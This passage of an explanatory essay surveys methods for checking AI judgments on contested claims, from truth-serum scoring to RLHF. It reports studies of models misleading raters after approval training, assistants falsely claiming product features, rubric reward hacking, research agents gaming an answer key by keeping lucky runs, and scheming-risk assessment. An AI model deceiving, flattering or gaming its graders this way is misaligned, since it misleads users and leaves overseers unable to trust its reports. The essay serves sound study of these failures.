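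Another approach compares judges' answers with their guesses about how the others will answer. The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people think it is, but the capital is Harrisburg, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) works through the example with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20%, who know about Harrisburg, answer "no" but predict that 80% will say "yes", because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction is then 92% "yes" and 8% "no". Since 20% actually answer "no", that answer is more popular than people predicted, so the "surprisingly popular" rule correctly selects it.

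The economist Dražen Prelec had earlier used the same comparison to reward individuals for honesty. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that are "more common than collectively predicted". A person who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean (an average that multiplies the numbers instead of adding them) of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term penalizes the gap between the person's own predictions p_j and the actual shares x_j, summed over all possible answers j. It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

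In the Pennsylvania example, the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 6.6%, so the people who know about Harrisburg earn ln(0.20/0.066), or 1.11, from the first term. They lose nothing on the second term because they predicted the shares exactly. The others lose 0.14 on each term and score −0.28.

People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do. Each person should therefore expect their own opinion to be the one that others are most likely to underestimate, so reporting it honestly gives them the best expected score. This holds even for people who know they are in a minority. The method suits disputes in which experts hide their views, as some virologists did over the origin of COVID-19. But because it rewards people for saying what they believe, a historian who is sincerely wrong about the New Deal still gets the best expected score by reporting that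 mistaken view.

The surprisingly popular rule needs stronger assumptions because it is meant to find the truth. People must answer honestly and predict others' answers without bias, and some must know the answer and understand why the rest do not. A mistaken minority can produce the same pattern of answers and predictions as an informed one. Suppose 10% of chemists in 1990 believed in cold fusion and correctly predicted that share, while the other 90% predicted only 3%. The rule would pick cold fusion because the actual share, 10%, is higher than the average prediction of 3.7%.

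On many contested claims, the rule would not favor either answer. Historians of the New Deal know roughly how many of their colleagues are on each side. If everyone predicts a 60–40 split and that is the result, neither answer is more popular than predicted. The rule works for the Harrisburg question because some people know a fact that others don't, which is seldom the case with a contested claim.

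### Predicting what other good judges will say

Reciprocal scoring also uses predictions about other people. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others developed it for questions whose answers may never be known. Two groups of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other group's median answer. That median is used in place of the true answer, much as superforecasters' opinion was in Alexander's bet on COVID-19.

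If a forecaster expects the other group to study the evidence carefully and reach the right answer, the best way to predict that group is to do the same. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard on a question that nobody will ever settle. It assumes that they have no better way to guess the other group's answer than to look for the truth.

That assumption fails for anyone who thinks the other group is mistaken. A geologist in 1930 who gave continental drift a 40% chance of being right, but knew that colleagues gave it 10%, would have scored best by answering 10%, so the method would have hidden the kind of judgment that later proved better.

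The same problem limits what reciprocal scoring can show about AI, as it does for any test that uses human opinion as the answer key. Researchers could give a panel of superforecasters an advantage, such as a month with the archives while the AI gets only a summary. If the AI then predicted the panel's verdict, that would be evidence of good judgment, but it would not show that the AI judges better than the panel.

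### Accuracy from agreement alone

It is sometimes possible to work out how accurate judges are from how often they agree. Suppose two judges answer many yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. If they are right with probabilities a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to find each judge's accuracy. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. B and C are right 80% and 70% of the time. The equations have one other solution, in which A, B and C are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so choosing the first solution requires assuming that the judges are better than chance.

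A more elaborate version of this idea works well on people. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), 376 people gave probabilities for 1,200 general knowledge claims, such as whether the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. A typical person was right 62% of the time, and a majority vote about 70%. Stinson and colleagues estimated each person's accuracy and overconfidence from these probabilities alone, and gave more weight to the better judges. The result was about as accurate as that of a method that estimated them using 600 claims with known answers, which was right about 82% of the time.

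Getting well-calibrated probabilities still required some known answers, because people's ratings alone don't show how far they rest on the same evidence.

The method gives very inaccurate results if two of the judges are copies. Suppose A and B are the same AI model and always give the same answer, C is independent of them, and all three are right 70% of the time. A and B will each agree with C on 58% of questions, and the equations will then give an accuracy of 100% for A and B and 58% for C.

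### Many answers from one model

A crowd made of copies violates most of the assumptions behind these methods. People differ in what they know, so a few may know about Harrisburg when most do not. Copies of a model have the same knowledge, and their answers differ only because of randomness. A majority vote can remove that randomness but may do little else. In a mathematics experiment in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), the majority of 17 answers from one source was right 63.9% of the time, and a single answer was right 64.1% of the time. On programming tasks, voting helped by about five points.

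Copies can still help show what a model believes. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score to train a small model without an answer key. For each true-or-false question, they took 64 answers from the model, each with a prediction of how people would answer, and rewarded the answers that were more common than predicted. After training, the model changed 4% of its answers when a user stated an opinion, down from 23%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

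This worked because the model often knew the right answer and was giving in to the user. Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the score draws out what the model believes, which may be wrong. If all 64 answers agree and predict full agreement, each scores zero, whether right or wrong. If every copy reported the opposite of what it believed, the answers would score as well as honest ones.

Using different models doesn't necessarily supply the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule needs. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that picking a single model's "surprisingly likely" answers raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on a test about common falsehoods. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models, neither the surprisingly popular rule nor any of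 four other ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. On 35 very hard questions, doing the reverse of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time. That result is weak evidence about questions in general, because the test's designers had kept questions that leading models got wrong.

The same experiment counts against using reciprocal scoring on AI. The models were much better at predicting one another's answers than at judging which answers were true. Some pairs of models even matched noticeably more often than chance when they were shown a random string of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, although no choice was correct. Models rewarded for predicting one another could therefore score well without looking at the evidence.

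Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and a group of different models chose among them by consensus. On one set of problems, the group's choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the first model's most common answer. These problems had definite answers, and the models' errors on them were less correlated. Nobody has shown that the same is true of disputes about history.

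A related method, peer prediction, is better at catching dishonest answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) presents a version in which a small model estimates how likely one AI is to give a certain answer, then estimates again after reading a second AI's answer. The second AI's score is the logarithm of the new estimate divided by the old one. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Honest answers tend to improve the estimate because they contain information about the same world the other AIs are describing.

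Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from a model about 60 times smaller. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy. When they instead asked a small model to judge answers directly, it did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the larger model was more than 100 times the size of the smaller one.

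The proof behind the method assumes either that the participants start with the same beliefs or that there are many participants with varied beliefs. It doesn't cover AIs that coordinate their lies. A sincere mistake shared by all the AIs would also pass, because one AI's wrong answer would predict the others' very well.

Disagreement among models is a useful warning, but discussion can remove it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of models gave 24 wrong majority verdicts before any discussion, and 16 of these were split votes, which would have given a user reason to be careful. After three rounds of debate, the panel gave 22 wrong verdicts, all unanimous. Anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore record each model's verdict before it sees the others'.

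### Experts who can only say what is wrong

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but many can rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

Each question has K options, and each option has its own specialist. Researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says no, the researchers have ruled out one randomly chosen wrong option. They then count how often the AI had picked it. Call this share q. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). So q is the AI's error rate divided by K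 − 1, which gives

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)q.

If each question has four options and the AI picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, even though nobody has identified the right answer to any of the questions.

This method needs more questions than an ordinary answer key to reach the same precision, about 3.9 times as many for an AI that is 70% accurate on questions with four options. With 1,000 questions, the estimate of that AI's accuracy is typically off by nearly three percentage points by chance. Questions with more options make the method need even more of them. On a set of financial reports from 16 industries, Yin and colleagues got very unstable estimates until they enlarged the set. They made their labels from existing answer keys, so they have not yet shown that real specialists can supply them.

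The method might suit a historical dispute over which of five people wrote an anonymous pamphlet. A biographer of one candidate may know that the candidate was at sea that year, but have no opinion about the other four. The candidate to be ruled out has to be chosen at random, because experts left to themselves would start with the least plausible ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and nearly always picks the same plausible rival when it is wrong. If experts only ever rule out an implausible candidate that the AI picks 1% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy of 96%.

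Mistakes by the specialists cause the opposite problem. If 5% of the options they rule out are correct, an AI that is always right will pick a ruled-out option 5% of the time. With four options, the formula then gives an accuracy of 85% rather than 100%. As the AI improves, the specialists' mistakes account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

This makes the method hard to use on the claims people argue about most. Informed people still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 because nobody can confidently rule out either main hypothesis. And on a yes-or-no question, an expert who could rule out one answer would already know that the other was correct.

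### Failing tells more than passing

All the methods except the last calculate scores from answers alone, so the same answers about the origin of COVID-19 would produce the same scores whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory. Passing can therefore support an AI's verdict only if we also assume something about how answers depend on the truth, such as that the judges err independently or that some of them know the answer. Specialists who rule out options bring in outside knowledge, but we then have to assume they are right.

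Researchers can test these assumptions on questions with known answers, for example by measuring how often a group of models makes the same mistake. The results may not carry over to contested claims, and the same is true of a forecasting record.

The methods are more useful for rejecting judges than for approving them. Suppose half of all AI judges are good, and that a good one passes a consistency test 95% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. An AI that fails has only a 9% chance of being good, while one that passes has a 66% chance. Passing four such tests would raise this to 93% if the tests were independent. But if developers trained their models on the tests until bad judges also passed 95% of the time, an AI that passed all four would still have only a 50% chance of being good.

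## What goes wrong when an AI is trained on people's approval of its verdicts?

Developers can't train an AI on the right answers to contested claims, because nobody knows them. They can instead have people rate its verdicts and train it to earn higher ratings, but the AI can learn to win approval without becoming a better judge.

Training an AI on people's approval of its verdicts is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers already use to make chatbots more helpful. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

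### How convincing mistakes survive

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts on disputes about the New Deal. Of these, 700 are right, 200 contain clumsy mistakes and 100 contain convincing ones. Historians approve 90% of the right verdicts, 10% of the clumsy mistakes and 95% of the convincing mistakes, which read better than the right verdicts because they leave out awkward evidence. If each round of training changes the share of each kind of verdict in proportion to its approval rate, the shares change as follows.

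| Rounds of training | Right | Clumsy mistakes | Convincing mistakes | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 85% | 3% | 13% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.3% | 14% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 91.0% |
| 36 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92.5% |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the clumsy mistakes, then falls as convincing mistakes slowly replace correct verdicts. Approval rises throughout, so the historians would think the AI was still improving.

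If the historians approved only 85% of the convincing mistakes, training would eliminate those too. Training on approval therefore works as long as evaluators prefer the truth to any mistake the AI can produce. That condition is hard to meet when a capable AI can produce many different mistakes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. If a model agrees with the user with probability p before training, light training changes that probability by about

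β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

If raters slightly prefer agreement, the difference in rewards is positive and the model becomes more sycophantic. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, where it is about 25 times as large as when p is 1%. A small bias among raters therefore does little harm on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer, and the most harm where its answers are evenly split, as they may well be on a contested claim. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But measuring sycophancy requires knowing which beliefs are false, which nobody knows for contested claims.

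### What experiments have found

In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten to judge each program. Training raised people's approval of the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. The share of wrong answers that people accepted also rose, by 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

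Much of this effect may have come from faults in the software. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human judges. They still accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

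The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. But people judging contested claims also lack the facts that would settle them, so their situation may be closer to the faulty experiment than to the corrected one.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later studied this situation deliberately, using small models as shopping assistants for customers who could see only the prices. When an assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was present 21% of the time before training for immediate customer satisfaction and 85% of the time afterward. When it had information that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 12% to 68%. Confusion about the products doesn't fully explain the change, because the model's own estimates, measured by the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, stayed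 much more accurate than its statements to customers.

Training for persuasion can also reduce accuracy without rewarding falsehood itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models discuss politics with 76,977 people in Britain. In one experiment, open models drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This moved people's opinions 2.3 points further on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But a model told to make up information made more false claims without being more persuasive. Models persuaded people by making more factual claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. A historian might likewise take a long list of facts as a sign of a good verdict.

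El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off with simulated voters. Training models to win votes increased their vote share by 4.9% and their disinformation by 22.3%, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

Developers can replace human raters with AI graders that check each answer against a list of criteria, but models learn to exploit those too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a strong AI grader. Three leading models compared its answers from before and after this training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when they did not. The later answers were more complete but also much longer and less factually correct. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded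 including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a cruder problem, in which an AI grader gave high scores to answers that simply claimed to be correct.

Training on people's approval can also make a model more accurate. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on everyday chat requests, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences and never saw a correct answer. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% it reached when trained on checked mathematics answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise sound reasoning. This fits the example of the historians, in which approval is a good guide if people like right answers best. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable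 case, because anyone who looks closely can often see a bad step in a proof.

### Correct findings, wrong conclusion

AI companies hope AI agents will do much of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that this research could be dangerously misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

The research would have to make an overall safety assessment by estimating the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Nobody can safely release the system to see what it does, so reviewers would have to decide how much they can learn from indirect tests and how to combine the results of many of them. Like judging contested claims, these tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise.

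Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Training on approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the system taking it.
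- Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so their findings are less independent than those of human researchers.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers miss connections between the findings.
- Some arguments may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

All five problems would apply to an AI that wrote history. Experiments support the points about approval and shared mistakes, but the point about incomprehensible arguments is mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much more often reviewers miss an AI's errors than a person's.

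They also argue that an assessment can be wrong when every finding in it is correct. Their example is a set of ten papers, each of which provides evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all of which rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose a reviewer starts at 50%, and each result is twice as probable if the system is safe. If the papers were independent, the odds would be 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of safety, and the risk of scheming would be about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The risk is then

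0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%,

or about 50 times higher. Checking the papers one at a time would not reveal this, because each is a correct account of what follows from the theory. Ten studies of the New Deal that all used the same unemployment figures could mislead historians in the same way.

An AI could make the connections easier to trace by picking out a few key papers, but reviewers would then have to trust its choice. Debate might expose a flaw in a single paper, but Bowkis and colleagues think no existing oversight method deals satisfactorily with combining correlated evidence.

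### Trusting the wrong tool

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers a future in which AI does most of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true. It warns of two main risks. First, powerful tools could steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, because the developers had no ground truth to test them against. Second, people could come to trust a tool that doesn't deserve it, and this trust could become hard to reverse because the tool keeps recommending itself.

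Both risks can arise without bad intentions. A mediocre tool could win many users just by being the first available, and its owner would have a commercial reason to let it praise itself and disparage its rivals.

People are poor at noticing a misleading adviser unless they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI. Some talked to an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others to one that always argued for the wrong one. The figures show how often the AI persuaded people.

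| | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI that was always wrong persuaded people at least as often as one that was always right. Trust in the AI tended to start high and fall only when people saw it make mistakes. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

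Contested claims provide no such feedback, so a bad AI judge could keep its users' trust for years. The experiment leaves out some protections, though. People had only a few minutes with one adviser on deliberately difficult questions, whereas users of a real tool could compare it with others or read what its critics write.

Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle arguments about which to trust. Small organisations with no stake in the result could evaluate the tools much more cheaply than build their own. Forethought is less sure that delaying these tools would help, since one of them would still have to come first.

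### Practising on questions with answers

One remedy is to train an AI on questions where people can recognise good work and hope that its good habits carry over to questions where they can't. Joshua Clymer proposes a version of this in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Graders would score an AI on how it updates its beliefs in response to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, not on whether they like its conclusion. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how a student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. Several AIs trained in slightly different ways would then debate the hard questions and give a combined answer.

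Clymer would test the method by withholding everything published after 2020 from the AIs, then checking whether they make better forecasts than people and rediscover the main results of later research. He would consider an AI worth trusting if it reached better conclusions than people would, even if it kept some of their biases.

Clymer acknowledges that the proposal depends on the AI making an honest effort and continuing to do so on questions that nobody can grade. Critics who replied to him doubt that training can ensure this. One worried that sloppy AI research would be subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that an AI trained to look for subtle mistakes should find them at least as well as people do. That would be enough to match people, but it wouldn't ensure that the AI catches mistakes that people miss.

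Researchers study a related kind of transfer, called weak-to-strong generalisation, by having a weak model teach a strong one. The weak model plays the part of people teaching an AI that is more capable than they are. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If that is 80%, the teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the best possible score.

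In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better ways to teach a model to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days adjusting earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% in five days, which cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, though another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by only half a point, which could have been chance.

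The agents could submit their results for scoring against an answer key as often as they liked. They sometimes used this to cheat, for example by repeating a method with different random settings and keeping the luckiest result. Contested claims have no answer key, so agents couldn't search for a method this way. Researchers would have to borrow a method that worked elsewhere, and the result with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can stop working even when the task is similar.

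Yin and colleagues also found that training on checked mathematics answers transferred only partly to open-ended conversation. It raised their model's win rate on a conversation test from 4% to 30%, while training on approval raised it to 61%. Another AI chose the winners by preference, so the test did not measure whether the answers were true.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to measure how well training transfers to tasks whose results nobody can score. They suggest studying transfer on questions that are hard for laypeople but easy for experts, with laypeople training the AI and experts checking what it has learned. This would show whether an AI can surpass the people who trained it on questions experts can already answer, but not whether it can surpass the experts.

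### Reading what the model believes

If training on approval changes a model's answers more than its beliefs, researchers could try to read those beliefs directly, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. One approach uses a truth probe, a small program that searches the numbers the model computes while processing text for a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

Most probes learn from examples with known answers. Another kind, called contrast-consistent search, uses only pairs of opposite statements. It gives a score a to a statement and b to its negation, both between 0 and 1, and looks for a pattern that minimises

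(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as probabilities should. The second is small when one of the scores is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

This doesn't show which end of the scale means "true", since swapping all the scores would fit equally well. The pattern also might not represent truth. On the New Deal, the probe could easily find "most historians believe this" instead, because that also gets opposite answers for a statement and its negation.

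One of the methods Claude found in the weak-to-strong experiment uses such a probe and recovered 0.93 of the gap. It decided which end of the scale was which by choosing the orientation that agreed more often with the weak teacher. The method also used the teacher's labels and several other steps, so the result can't be credited to the probe alone. It would also need a teacher who was right more often than not, which is hard to establish when the teachers are historians who have argued over a question for decades.

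A probe did much worse in the 2024 experiment on misleading answers. It had detected deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at detecting answers that had become misleading through RLHF. The software faults make this result hard to interpret, however, because a model that has seen only the first tenth or so of a story may have no hidden knowledge of the answer for a probe to find.

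The shopping assistants are more encouraging, because their estimates stayed more accurate than their sales talk. A good probe could expose an AI that privately gave the New Deal a 30% chance of having ended the Depression but told an admirer of Roosevelt that it surely had, though the probe couldn't show whether 30% was right. Clymer doubts that probes will be needed if developers can build AIs that make an honest effort.

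### Scientists persuade one another too

Human experts also learn from approval. A historian gets a job, a grant or a good review by convincing other historians, and some historians are bound to learn what their colleagues like to hear. Science has still made a great deal of progress, so perhaps training on approval is less dangerous than it looks.

Bowkis and colleagues credit much of this progress to repeated testing. Scientists build on one another's ideas, and a false idea sooner or later leads to an experiment that fails or a machine that doesn't work. This happens more reliably in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, than in psychology. In safety research, a mistake might lead to the release of a dangerous AI before anyone could correct the mistake.

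A wrong verdict about history seldom does such immediate harm, so people can wait for a correction, and for some claims one may come. DNA tests and seafloor measurements proved confident majorities wrong, and they would have proved an AI trained to please those majorities wrong too. But no machine will fail if historians are wrong about the New Deal. Historians have worked without this kind of correction for ninety years, so an AI that also lacks it is not necessarily at a disadvantage.

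The AI faces much stronger pressure to please than a historian does. A historian may receive a few hundred reviews in a career. In each of the main training runs by Yin and colleagues, a small model received scores for about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours. Historians also learn from different teachers and have rivals who gain by exposing their mistakes, whereas millions of people may consult the same AI.

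Developers could recreate some of that rivalry by keeping a group of evaluators out of the training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their three leading models. If the training evaluators' approval keeps rising while the other group's stalls, the AI is probably learning to please its evaluators. In one of their runs with a weak grader, the share of newly credited points that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. This check can't catch a mistake that both groups find convincing, such as an error in books they have all read.
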